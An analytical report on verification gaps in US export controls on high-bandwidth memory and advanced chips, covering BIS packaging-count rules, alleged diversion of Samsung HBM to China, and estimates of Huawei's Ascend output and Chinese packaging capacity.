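If the exporter cannot resolve the red flag, it must report to BIS within 60 days of finding the discrepancy. The report gives the date of shipment, the quantities sent and returned, the designer or consignee, the packager's name and address, the end use, and what the exporter has done or plans to do about the problem. The exporter can email the report as a spreadsheet.

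As the table shows, the rule makes no allowance for scrap. It counts only stacks in finished chips, so every shipment from an honest packager with a 98% yield, about what TSMC reports for its mature lines, would raise a red flag. The exporter could presumably resolve it by establishing that the other 2,000 stacks are in failed packages, but the rule doesn't specify what proof is sufficient or require the packager to return failed packages. If the exporter accepts the packager's figures without checking them, a packager with a true yield of 99% could report 98% and keep 1,000 good stacks.

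If every package worked, the same 1,000 stacks could go missing without raising a red flag, enough for 125 accelerators with eight stacks each. That loss is small, but it could recur with every shipment, and ten shipments of this size could supply 1,250 accelerators. Because the tolerance is a percentage, the allowed loss also grows with volume.

The text is a little inconsistent about losses below 1%. One paragraph requires the exporter to confirm that the two numbers match, apparently exactly, but the reporting paragraph applies only to losses above 1%. An exporter with 500 stacks missing has no red flag to resolve but can't truthfully say that the numbers match.

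The rule also allows a long delay before BIS learns of a discrepancy. If packaging under the exception took about eight weeks, as it does at TSMC, the exporter could not finish its count for at least that long. It would then have 60 days from identifying a discrepancy to report it. BIS might therefore not hear of a problem until almost four months after the memory left, even if shipping took no time. An exporter that shipped monthly could send one or two more consignments to the same packager before it had counted the first.

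The rule also sets no deadline for matching the stacks sent to a packager against those returned in finished chips. If the packager returns chips in batches, most of the stacks will be missing from the first batch because they are still on the production line, so the exporter has to decide when a shortfall is real. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was more specific in a later exception for chip manufacturing outside China, which requires a count of controlled items into and out of each facility, with records updated at least every six months. That exception is part of the January 2025 "AI diffusion" rule, which BIS said a few months later it would not enforce.

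The halt on shipments binds only the exporter that found the discrepancy. Another memory maker could keep supplying the same packager, because it would not know about the problem unless BIS or the first exporter told it.

### What is known about its use

The Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't seem to have changed the exception since publishing it in December 2024. In March 2026, the bureau's online copy of the regulations cited only the original rule for this exception, but listed January 2025 amendments for each of the three exceptions that follow it.

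BIS expected about ten notifications a year under the exception. No discrepancy report or enforcement case appears to be public. This is weak evidence that the counts have balanced, because companies send their reports to BIS privately and the exception does not require BIS to publish them. It may also be that hardly anyone uses the exception, given how old the memory must be and how far the chips must travel.

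The rule shows that a government can write a packaging count into law in about a page and base it on numbers companies already have. It is weaker evidence that such a count works, because there are no public results and no inspectors at the packaging site. The exporter does the counting, and it has a commercial interest in continuing to sell memory.

### Memory that reportedly reached China inside finished packages

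In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis alleged that Samsung HBM was still reaching China despite the controls, inside packages assembled in Taiwan. According to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, supplied the memory to Faraday, which designs chips for other companies. Faraday had SPIL, the ASE subsidiary, package it with a cheap logic die, then shipped the packages to China, where companies could recover the memory for use in other chips.

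SemiAnalysis believes that the design of these packages, unlike that of ordinary ones, made the memory easy to recover.

SemiAnalysis offers circumstantial evidence, citing a surge in CoAsia's revenue in 2025, just after the controls came into force. The surge fits the allegation, but revenue figures can't show what happened to the memory in China or what each company knew about it.

Samsung said it "continues to strictly comply" with export rules, the news site GMX reported in October 2025. Samsung was responding to findings about the components in Huawei's AI chips, and its statement did not address CoAsia. No authority appears to have announced a case against Samsung, CoAsia, Faraday or SPIL over the alleged shipments.

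It is unclear whether the shipments broke the law. Patel and colleagues called them "technically allowed", because the controls cover HBM on its own and the finished packages were below the performance limits. But finished packages are exempt only if their dominant function is processing. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues described the chips as non-functional. If that is right, it is hard to see how the chips met this condition. Grunewald and Akula urged BIS in February 2026 to investigate whether companies in Taiwan or South Korea had knowingly violated the controls.

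The alleged route was also outside License Exception HBM, which doesn't allow sales to distributors. A South Korean company generally needs no US licence to sell HBM to a Taiwanese one, unless the seller knows the memory is for a company headquartered in China or another embargoed place. So the exception probably didn't require anyone to count these stacks.

A count would not have caught the problem anyway. Suppose SPIL had received 100,000 stacks under the exception and packaged them all, four to a chip. As a Taiwanese-owned packager, it would only have had to write a letter stating, truthfully, that it had packaged the memory and sent the chips to their designer. If the rule had instead required SPIL to return the chips for counting, the exporter would have found all 100,000 stacks in 25,000 chips.

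If buyers in China then recovered every stack, they would have enough for 12,500 accelerators with eight stacks each, as in Huawei's Ascend 910C. That is a hundred times what they could get from a loss of exactly 1%. Some memory would presumably be damaged, but even if only half survived, they would still have fifty times as much. Tightening the tolerance from 1% to 0.1% would not prevent this.

The count ends when the finished chips ship to their buyer, and it assumes that the memory stays in them. Under an agreement to limit AI chips, a country could exploit this by declaring a large output of weak processors with a lot of memory, then moving that memory to accelerators on an undeclared packaging line. Inspectors would need to check whether each declared product made sense. A processor too slow to use its memory's bandwidth has no ordinary commercial reason to carry HBM, which Grunewald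 and Akula say now makes up half the production cost of an AI chip.

By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that the shipments through CoAsia and Faraday had stopped. SemiAnalysis had told others privately about the shipments in late January and published its findings later, and the revenue figures had since returned to normal. It warned that HBM could still be reaching China in other ways. Grunewald and Akula also said this route had closed, but they relied on SemiAnalysis, so this is not independent confirmation.

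Similar shipments were in the news again in November 2026. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a technique that was spreading among smugglers, who exploit the fact that the US ban covers HBM shipped on its own. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* reported that they ship the memory in packages with cheap processors so that it looks like a legal export. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* named Samsung and SK Hynix as makers of the memory. If these reports are right, the practice continued after the Taiwanese route ended.

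Grunewald and Akula propose that BIS warn chipmakers and packagers to watch for orders in which the memory would be easy to remove after export. This seems a sensible place to start, because the packager sees the design before assembling anything and can compare it with other customers' products. But a packager paid for the work has little reason to refuse it, and BIS has few staff to check. So they also want Congress to reward whistleblowers with money from the penalties and to raise BIS's budget by 60%, to $303 million.

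## The US rule that relies on packagers to verify transistor counts

In October 2024, TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key computing die in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI accelerators, although Huawei had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. TSMC had made the dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), Sophgo ordered them in 2023 and 2024 as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, wrote that Huawei obtained "millions" of dies this way, from wafers worth roughly $500 million. Both figures are SemiAnalysis estimates. TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns and faces a potential $1 billion penalty.

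Moolenaar describes these as exports of unpackaged dies, so TSMC would never have handled the finished processors.

In January 2025, BIS announced that it was adding Sophgo and 15 other organisations to the Entity List, which restricts trade with named companies (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence*, 2025). It also announced what became known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Under this rule, whether a chip needs an export licence can depend on a packager's count of its transistors.

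### Every advanced logic chip is a suspected AI chip

A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs and may not know how powerful the finished chips will be. In October 2023 BIS told foundries to treat HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a sign that a product probably needed a licence. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A customer could also order a die just below the transistor threshold and hire a packager to build it into a more powerful product.

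Under the new rule, a foundry or packager that exports a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres. Because 16/14 nm is several generations behind today's 3 nm, the presumption also covers many processors for phones, PCs and networks. Unless the company can overcome the presumption, it must treat the chip as controlled, which in 2025 meant getting a US licence to ship it to any country.

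The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers. BIS expected it to matter mainly when a foundry ships chips to their designer or to a packager. Companies had to comply from 31 January 2025, about two weeks after BIS published the rule.

### Three ways to overcome the presumption

If BIS trusts the designer, the foundry needs only a data sheet or similar statement from the designer showing that the chip is below the performance limits. BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Apple. It also accepts "authorized" designers for a limited period. These must be headquartered in Taiwan or a listed allied country, have no parent company in China or another embargoed place, and agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

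A foundry can also overcome the presumption by packaging the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed places, and formally stating that the finished package has fewer transistors than the limit. BIS relies on this statement, called an attestation.

The remaining way is for an approved packager to do the packaging and make the same attestation.

The transistor count is for designers that BIS has not vetted, so nobody has to count transistors when the designer is Nvidia. The unvetted designers were mostly smaller companies, according to a report in a Korean trade newspaper (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). Chinese designers could not become approved or authorized. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, advised them to switch to approved packagers outside China.

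### How the count works

BIS defines the approximate number of transistors in a die as:

Transistors in a die = transistors per mm² that the process can fit × die area in mm²

A package's total is the sum across all its logic dies made at 16/14 nm or below. This method probably overstates the true transistor count, since few designs fill every square millimetre. If the result is still below the limit, the company can stop there. If it is close to the limit, the company can use standard design software to estimate the count from the chip's layout file.

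Suppose a process fits 100 million transistors per mm² and a customer orders dies of 200 mm². Each die has 20 billion transistors, which is below the limit of 30 billion. If a packager joins two of them, the package has 40 billion and is over the limit. A foundry that ships bare dies can measure each one but can't tell how many will go into each package, while the packager can because it assembles them.

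The rule sets higher limits for chips without HBM in certain years:

| Year in which the export is completed | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion, read literally |
| 2029 onwards | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

The lack of a higher limit for 2028 is probably a drafting mistake. The limit is 35 billion transistors for exports "completed in 2027" and 40 billion for those in 2029 or later. BIS corrected another part of the rule in February 2025 but repeated these dates. The two-die package in the example would fail even in 2029, because it has 40 billion transistors and the rule requires fewer than that.

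### Why BIS chose transistors over performance

BIS legally defines an AI chip by its performance. A chip is in the most tightly controlled category if its "total processing performance" is at least 4,800. This is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800. A chip that scores at least 1,600 is also in this category if its performance per square millimetre is high enough.

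A foundry can't easily check a performance claim, even when it does the packaging itself. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and BIS notes that performance is hard to assess even with the file. BIS therefore wanted measures that companies could verify. A foundry knows immediately which process it used, and it can establish the transistor count by communicating with the packager.

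But a transistor count is only a rough substitute for performance. A large processor for an ordinary PC could exceed the limit and be useless for training AI. Missing an advanced AI chip matters more for security. BIS considers it very unlikely that a package below the limit is such a chip, but its own definitions make this possible. A chip with a score of 1,600 is controlled if its performance per square millimetre is at least 5.92, which means an area of up to 270 mm². On the same process as before, 270 mm² holds 27 billion transistors, so a packager could truthfully attest that a controlled chip had fewer than 30 billion.

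The transistor count also wouldn't have exposed the alleged shipments of Samsung memory described earlier, in which SPIL joined HBM to a cheap logic die. A cheap die presumably has few transistors, so SPIL could have reported the count accurately and still passed.

The rule would have been much more useful against Sophgo. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have vouched for its own chips, and TSMC could not have sent it bare dies based on its order alone. Either TSMC or an approved packager would have had to assemble the processors, and would then have seen how many dies went into each one and whether it had HBM.

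### The packagers BIS trusts

The 2025 list of approved packagers has 24 companies, including TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel and Samsung. Six are South Korean, and none has its headquarters in China. BIS compiled the list by identifying packagers that already handled advanced logic chips, then vetting each one using public information and other information the US government had.

Companies that apply to join the list must describe their ownership, including any links to governments or armed forces, and say which advanced chips they expect to handle. They must also keep records and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. The original 24 may not have made the same promises, since BIS listed them without waiting for applications. BIS said only that it would contact them to ensure continued compliance.

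The rule is stricter about location for foundries than for packagers. A foundry can attest to its own packaging only if it does the work outside China and other embargoed places. The rule sets no such condition for approved packagers, so they could apparently attest to chips they assembled in China. CSIS cites reports that TSMC stopped sending orders to packaging sites in China, even those belonging to approved companies, which seems more cautious than the rule required.

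### Who reports to BIS

Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the authorized designers they serve. Each report lists every designer's name and address, the controlled or presumed AI chips it bought, and the quantity. The first report was due by 31 May 2025.

The foundry also completes a questionnaire about the designer. Some questions concern whether the company is real, such as whether it lacks a website, has an invalid address, or has a phone number from another country. Others concern the order, such as whether the quantity is too large for a company of that size or the customer is paying too much. A "yes" is a red flag that the foundry must resolve before it goes ahead.

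These reports leave out most AI chips, because foundries don't have to report sales to approved designers, which include the companies that make nearly all AI accelerators. For example, BIS would learn how many chips a little-known start-up in Taiwan had bought, but not how many Nvidia had. Approved packagers don't have to file regular reports either, although BIS reserved the right to demand them from any that cause concern. BIS therefore can't calculate a material balance from the figures it receives.

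BIS expected the new requests and reports to produce 1,704 submissions and take 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. That seems optimistic for the questionnaire alone. CSIS expected the heaviest burden to fall on foundries and doubted that BIS had the capacity to enforce the rule.

### What the chip industry objected to

In March 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the main US trade body for chipmakers, sent BIS its comments. Its most telling objection is that the packager must attest before there is a finished package to examine. When the designer is neither approved nor authorized, a foundry needs the packager's attestation before it can ship the dies to that packager. The packager can therefore only attest to the design it plans to build, using technical details from the foundry.

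The association asked BIS to drop this requirement for shipments to approved packagers. That would not weaken the rule much, because the packager has to overcome the same presumption when it exports the finished chips, and by then it can examine them. But it would let dies leave the foundry before anyone had vouched for the product.

The association also pointed out that only the company that assembles a package can check the transistor count, yet the rule lets companies that only test chips apply for approved status. It wanted BIS to limit that status to designers and companies that do the assembly.

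The association also asked BIS to leave "dummy" transistors out of the count. These do no computing, and designers add them so that etching and polishing affect the whole die evenly. The request is reasonable in engineering terms, but someone would have to identify the dummies, most obviously the designer, and BIS had chosen to count transistors so that it would not have to rely on the designer.

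The association proposed several exemptions as well:

- **Small chips.** It suggested exempting chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, if necessary only those without HBM or an equivalent. The total for the package would still matter, since four such dies could together exceed 30 billion.
- **Prototypes.** Several customers often share one wafer to try out their designs, and each receives a few hundred dies. The association offered a ceiling of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer for each production run. Six hundred dies could supply at most 300 accelerators with two dies each, which is a small risk unless the same customer keeps coming back.
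- **Test chips.** Foundries make these to check their own processes and get them back after packaging.

Finally, it asked whether approval of a parent company extends to its subsidiaries, which the rule doesn't specify. For example, the list includes ASE but not its subsidiary SPIL.

BIS does not seem to have published a reply to these comments. Its later amendments changed deadlines and tightened the rule for some designers. In November 2026 it still described a presumption covering all logic chips at 16/14 nm and below, with a basic limit of 30 billion transistors, so it apparently did not adopt the exemption for small chips.

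### Was the rule still in force?

Under the original rule, designers could count as authorized without applying for approval until 13 April 2026. Six days before that deadline, BIS extended it to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications (*Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026). After the deadline, only designers that have applied can be authorized, and only for 180 days after applying.

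Packagers' transistor counts could therefore matter more in 2027 for small chip designers in allied countries. A start-up in Taiwan or Germany that has not applied will lose its authorized status, and its foundry will then need a transistor count or a licence.

There was some doubt about whether the rule had legal force. The worldwide licence requirement behind it first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had decided in May 2025 not to enforce. In his letter of 6 August 2026, Moolenaar warned that foundries might conclude they could again ship bare dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks, which he feared could lead to another case like Sophgo.

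This was a warning about what might happen. As far as Moolenaar knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the Foundry Due Diligence Rule throughout. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) described the rule as still in effect. BIS also extended a deadline under the rule in April 2026, which it would have been unlikely to do if it considered the rule no longer in force.

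Moolenaar suggested that BIS issue guidance like that of 31 May 2026, which confirmed that companies headquartered in China need licences for advanced chips wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). His alternative was for BIS to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate worldwide licence requirement for exports by foundries and packagers. Moolenaar also asked for a briefing by the end of August, including on whether BIS had found any chips diverted because companies had ignored the rule. BIS does not appear to have answered him publicly.

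### The November 2026 amendment

A new rule addressed the question three months later. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. It also amends the presumption for foundries and packagers, so the presumption still stands. The new rule is mostly about Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to BIS's announcement (2026), so Moolenaar's letter may have had little influence on it.

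The amendment makes the packager's count much less important. Foundries and packagers can no longer use a transistor count to clear chips for designers located in, or with a parent company in, countries on three US lists of concern, which include China and Russia. The same applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers can reportedly now overcome the presumption only by being approved or authorized. Chinese designers can't be either, so their foundries now need a licence.

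The rule is reportedly meant to stop Chinese-owned front companies in Southeast Asia from ordering chips with transistor counts just below the limit from foundries in South Korea or Taiwan. An honest packager doesn't help much against this scheme, because it would correctly report that each package was below the limit, and the buyer could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. BIS has responded by vetting the designer instead.

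It is less certain how widely the presumption now applies. The November rule withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restores the earlier requirements for the three lists of concern and adds the five extra countries. BIS's summary of the rule does not mention the separate worldwide requirement for foundries that Moolenaar had proposed. A foundry may therefore no longer need a licence to send a presumed AI chip to a designer in, say, Germany, unless it knows that the designer belongs to a Chinese company. A front company that hid its Chinese owner from the foundry could then receive such chips without a licence.

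The November rule also kept the licence exception for chip manufacturing outside China, which came with a count of controlled items entering and leaving each facility. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

### Laboratory tests for chips sold to China

A separate rule from January 2026 does require testing of finished chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of exports of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance from the United States to China, but an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' capabilities before each shipment.

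The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It checks processing performance, memory bandwidth, the speed of connections to other chips, and the amount of memory in the package. The exporter must send BIS the laboratory's certificate before the chips leave.

| | Packager's attestation | Laboratory test |
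|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The foundry or an approved packager | An independent US laboratory |
| What they check | Number of transistors | Performance, bandwidth and memory |
| When | Possibly before the package exists | After the chip is finished |
| How many chips | The design, which applies to every unit | A sample from each shipment |

The laboratory measures the properties that BIS cares about, so it doesn't need a substitute like transistor count. Its weakness is sampling, because the rule lets the laboratory choose a representative sample but sets no minimum size. If one chip in a hundred were more powerful than declared, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). A sample of 300 would miss them 5% of the time. Sampling would easily detect large-scale cheating but could miss a few more powerful chips in a big shipment.

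The January rule also limits quantity. The total processing performance of a given product exported to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. BIS relies on the exporter's own sales data to apply this limit, and says it will routinely confirm that exporters' certifications are accurate.

This kind of testing can work only for finished chips that an exporter brings to the United States and declares. It would not have caught Sophgo, which was buying bare dies.

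## Huawei's Ascend chips and packaging inside China

US rules work through companies that need American permission or American technology. Once Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has the logic dies and memory for its Ascend accelerators inside China, neither TSMC nor BIS can see how many of those parts become finished chips.

Those chips are still a small part of the world's output. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power. The ratio is at most 6% within Epoch AI's ranges.

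### What is inside the 910C and the 950

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, has two large logic dies and eight 16 GB stacks of HBM, for a total of 128 GB. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC logic dies and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples.

The Ascend 950 of 2026 comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. Epoch AI estimated the die sizes and the production figures:

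| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Two of about 665 mm² | Two of about 400 mm² | Two of about 400 mm² |
| Memory | 128 GB of HBM | 128 GB, probably not HBM | 144 GB or 96 GB of HBM, in four stacks |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Estimated production in 2026 | 430,000 | 750,000 | 320,000 |

Huawei probably shrank the dies because it now depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, and SMIC's processes have more defects than TSMC's.

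Among Ascend chips, the 950PR matters most for an agreement that counts HBM stacks, because it may not use HBM. A picture said to show the chip has two logic dies in the middle and memory modules too far from them to be HBM. Epoch AI infers that the modules are something close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory used in phones. Huawei sells the 950PR for processing prompts, which needs less bandwidth than generating answers. If the inference is right, a count of HBM stacks would miss half of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 and about 43% of their combined computing power. A count of logic dies entering the packaging line would still include the 950PR.

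### Who packages them

The companies that package Huawei's chips are hard to identify. The most likely is SJ Semiconductor, in Jiangyin, north-west of Shanghai. Wang's *SJ Semiconductor advances 3D packaging as key Huawei partner* states the link in its headline and reports that the company has completed its third plant. SJ Semiconductor describes its customers only as leading companies in China and abroad.

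Chen and Li (2025), in *核心新股周巡礼系列 9*, a broker's Chinese-language digest of SJ Semiconductor's prospectus, cite a consultancy's estimate that the company earned about 85% of mainland China's 2.5D packaging revenue in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI computing production. These shares also imply that SJ Semiconductor packages a good part of Huawei's chips, unless Huawei does much of the packaging itself, which would not appear in anyone's revenue.

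The evidence for the 950 is much weaker. According to an unverified post in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, on an online defence forum, the packaging company Tongfu is developing a CoWoS-type process with SiCarrier, a toolmaker Huawei created.

Huawei may also bring packaging in-house. Patel and colleagues believe it wants to own the production of its logic dies, memory and packaging. Inspectors would find an in-house packaging line harder to check than an independent packager, because no outside customer would notice missing chips and no second company would hold matching invoices.

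### China's 2.5D packaging companies

SMIC and JCET, China's largest packager, founded SJ Semiconductor in 2014. The US Commerce Department put SJ Semiconductor on the Entity List in December 2020. SMIC sold its 56% stake for $397 million in 2021, and many observers saw the sale as an attempt to protect the company from US restrictions, according to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026).

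The company kept growing despite the restriction. Its revenue from multi-chip packaging, a category that includes 2.5D packaging and some phone chips, rose from 86 million yuan in 2022 to 2.08 billion in 2024.

SJ Semiconductor's half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), lists a mass-produced silicon interposer of up to about three reticles, close to the 3.3-reticle limit of TSMC's CoWoS-S. That is large enough for the 910C, whose dies and memory stacks cover about 2,300 mm², or 2.7 reticles, if the stacks have the standard footprint.

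SJ Semiconductor claims to be in the same generation as the world leaders in this kind of packaging, but its product list suggests a gap in the newer kinds. Its packaging with small silicon bridges has passed a full process trial but, unlike TSMC's CoWoS-L, is not in volume production. In the first half of 2026 the company developed a bridge process for six-reticle packages, slightly larger than the 5.5-reticle packages TSMC was already making in volume.

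The best available figures are for planned capacity. The company is putting money from its stock market listing towards a project that would add 16,000 wafers per month of multi-chip packaging, and another that would add 4,000 wafers per month for stacking dies vertically. The first project's added capacity would equal the highest estimate of TSMC's total CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023, but only about an eighth of the estimate for the end of 2026.

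Other companies have plans of similar size. JCET's shares rose by the daily limit of 10% after it announced a new Shanghai plant, according to Yicai's *China's Biggest Chip Packaging Firm JCET Soars on USD1.2 Billion Expansion* (2026). TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) counts nearly ten large projects that companies announced between May and July, worth almost 40 billion yuan. The ones it names do not include SJ Semiconductor's two new plants, which would add almost 20 billion. The sums below are the companies' own:

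| Company | Project | Billion yuan | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SJ Semiconductor | Expansion in Jiangyin | 9.8 | Construction began in May 2026 |
| SJ Semiconductor | Vertical stacking, Shanghai | 10 | Construction began in June 2026 |
| JCET | Multi-die packaging for AI servers, Shanghai | 7.8 | First phase to start production in late 2028 |
| Forehope | Four types of line, one of them 2.5D, Ningbo | 10.3 | Construction over eight years |
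| Union Semiconductor | Packaging for AI servers, Shanghai | At least 7.5 | Launched in July 2026 |

Tongfu also packages chips for AMD, partly in Malaysia. Liao's *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush* cites Chinese reports that Tongfu's plant in Penang has qualified a multi-chip product with 3 nm dies. Tongfu would be hard to place in an agreement that sorted packagers into a Chinese group and an American one.

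### Where the tools come from

Most packaging tools are easier for Chinese companies to buy than the tools for making advanced logic dies. Epoch AI compiled a list for hybrid bonding, a way of stacking dies by joining their copper contacts directly. Several of the same steps go into an ordinary silicon interposer:

| Step | Main suppliers | Under export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching deep holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam is, Tokyo Electron is not |
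| Lining the holes and filling them with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Grinding wafers thin | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Holding thin wafers on a temporary carrier | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Bonding dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Inspecting the result | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines and one of these suppliers, reports its Chinese revenue every quarter, which gives outsiders a rough signal of Chinese expansion. China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. The machines could be for memory or phone chips, so the figure is weak evidence about accelerators.

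Chinese substitutes are also appearing. The toolmaker Naura presented a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Liao lists Hwatsing for polishing and thinning and ACM Research Shanghai for copper plating. SJ Semiconductor has spent about 55 million yuan on testing domestic tools and materials. As these improve, export controls and foreign sales records will become less useful.

### Memory limits Chinese output more than packaging does

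In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis concluded that HBM was the bottleneck for Ascend production. They based this on estimates that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC through Sophgo, and that China had accumulated 13 million foreign HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. They expected the dies to be enough for 800,000 older, single-die 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

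A 910B uses four stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a 910C uses eight, so the TSMC dies alone would need 11.6 million stacks. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for another million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, which would need about 10 million more stacks. China therefore had far more logic dies than memory to package with them.

SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei produced 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025. It calculated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made 1.175 million that year and over five million 910Cs in 2026. Without foreign HBM, it expected about 300,000 in 2026, because CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce only about two million stacks. In trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography tools, which supports the view that HBM is limiting Huawei's production.

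Huawei has done better than that forecast, if Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips is right. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship that many. But only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use the slower memory, which SemiAnalysis had considered unsuitable for the leading models, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

Epoch AI's estimate of the remaining stockpile is a material balance done from outside. It starts from the same 13 million stacks, assumes that 80% went to Huawei, and assumes that 80% of packages work:

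| | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs | 1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 910Cs |

Epoch AI adds another 150,000 910Cs to its total because the use of smuggled memory in 2025 left some of the stockpile unused. It calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it is based on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue.

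How much is left depends heavily on the packaging yield. If the yield were 90% instead of 80%, the remaining stacks would make 410,000 chips, and at 70% they would make only 150,000. An inspector establishing China's opening stock would want the packagers' 2025 scrap records as much as a warehouse count.

Packaging capacity seems to have been a looser limit. A wafer has room for about 20 interposers large enough to hold the 910C's parts, assuming one interposer per chip and no gaps between the parts. At an 80% yield, the 653,000 910Cs in SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 would have needed about 41,000 wafers, or 3,400 per month. TSMC used roughly 15 times as many wafers for the chips its customers shipped that year. SJ Semiconductor's planned capacity of 16,000 wafers per month could package about three million 910Cs a year, but filling those wafers would take about 31 million HBM stacks.

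SJ Semiconductor's multi-chip packaging revenue grew only 2.6% in the first half of 2026, to about 1.83 billion yuan, after years of very fast growth. Its costs rose over the same period, partly because it had added capacity. The company reports that the core materials for this kind of packaging are in short supply in China, but it doesn't name them. They could be HBM, substrates or something else. Since revenue barely grew despite the added capacity, a shortage of parts is probably limiting the company's output.

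The same results are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's production will nearly double this year. Huawei may be using other packagers, or most of the increase may come in the second half of the year, when the 950DT was due. The estimate may also be too high.

Packaging also limits Chinese output because every failed package destroys scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Raising the packaging yield from 80% to 95% would produce 19% more chips from the same HBM. Liao lists yield, HBM integration and interposer capacity among the remaining weaknesses of Chinese packagers, so packaging may become the main limit once memory is less scarce.

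### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI projects Huawei's production from the supply of Chinese HBM. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecasts of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM: 30,000 per month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. A smaller maker, XMC, adds a tenth as much, all for Huawei. Epoch AI then allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished chip, and uses Huawei's published plans to estimate how many Ascend chips the HBM stacks will supply.

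Using only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Even with the highest estimate for Huawei and the lowest for Nvidia, Nvidia would make over 20 times as much. Only smuggling on a very large scale would change this. Huawei would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output if it smuggled in ten times as much foreign HBM as it got from Chinese makers, which would cost over $40 billion.

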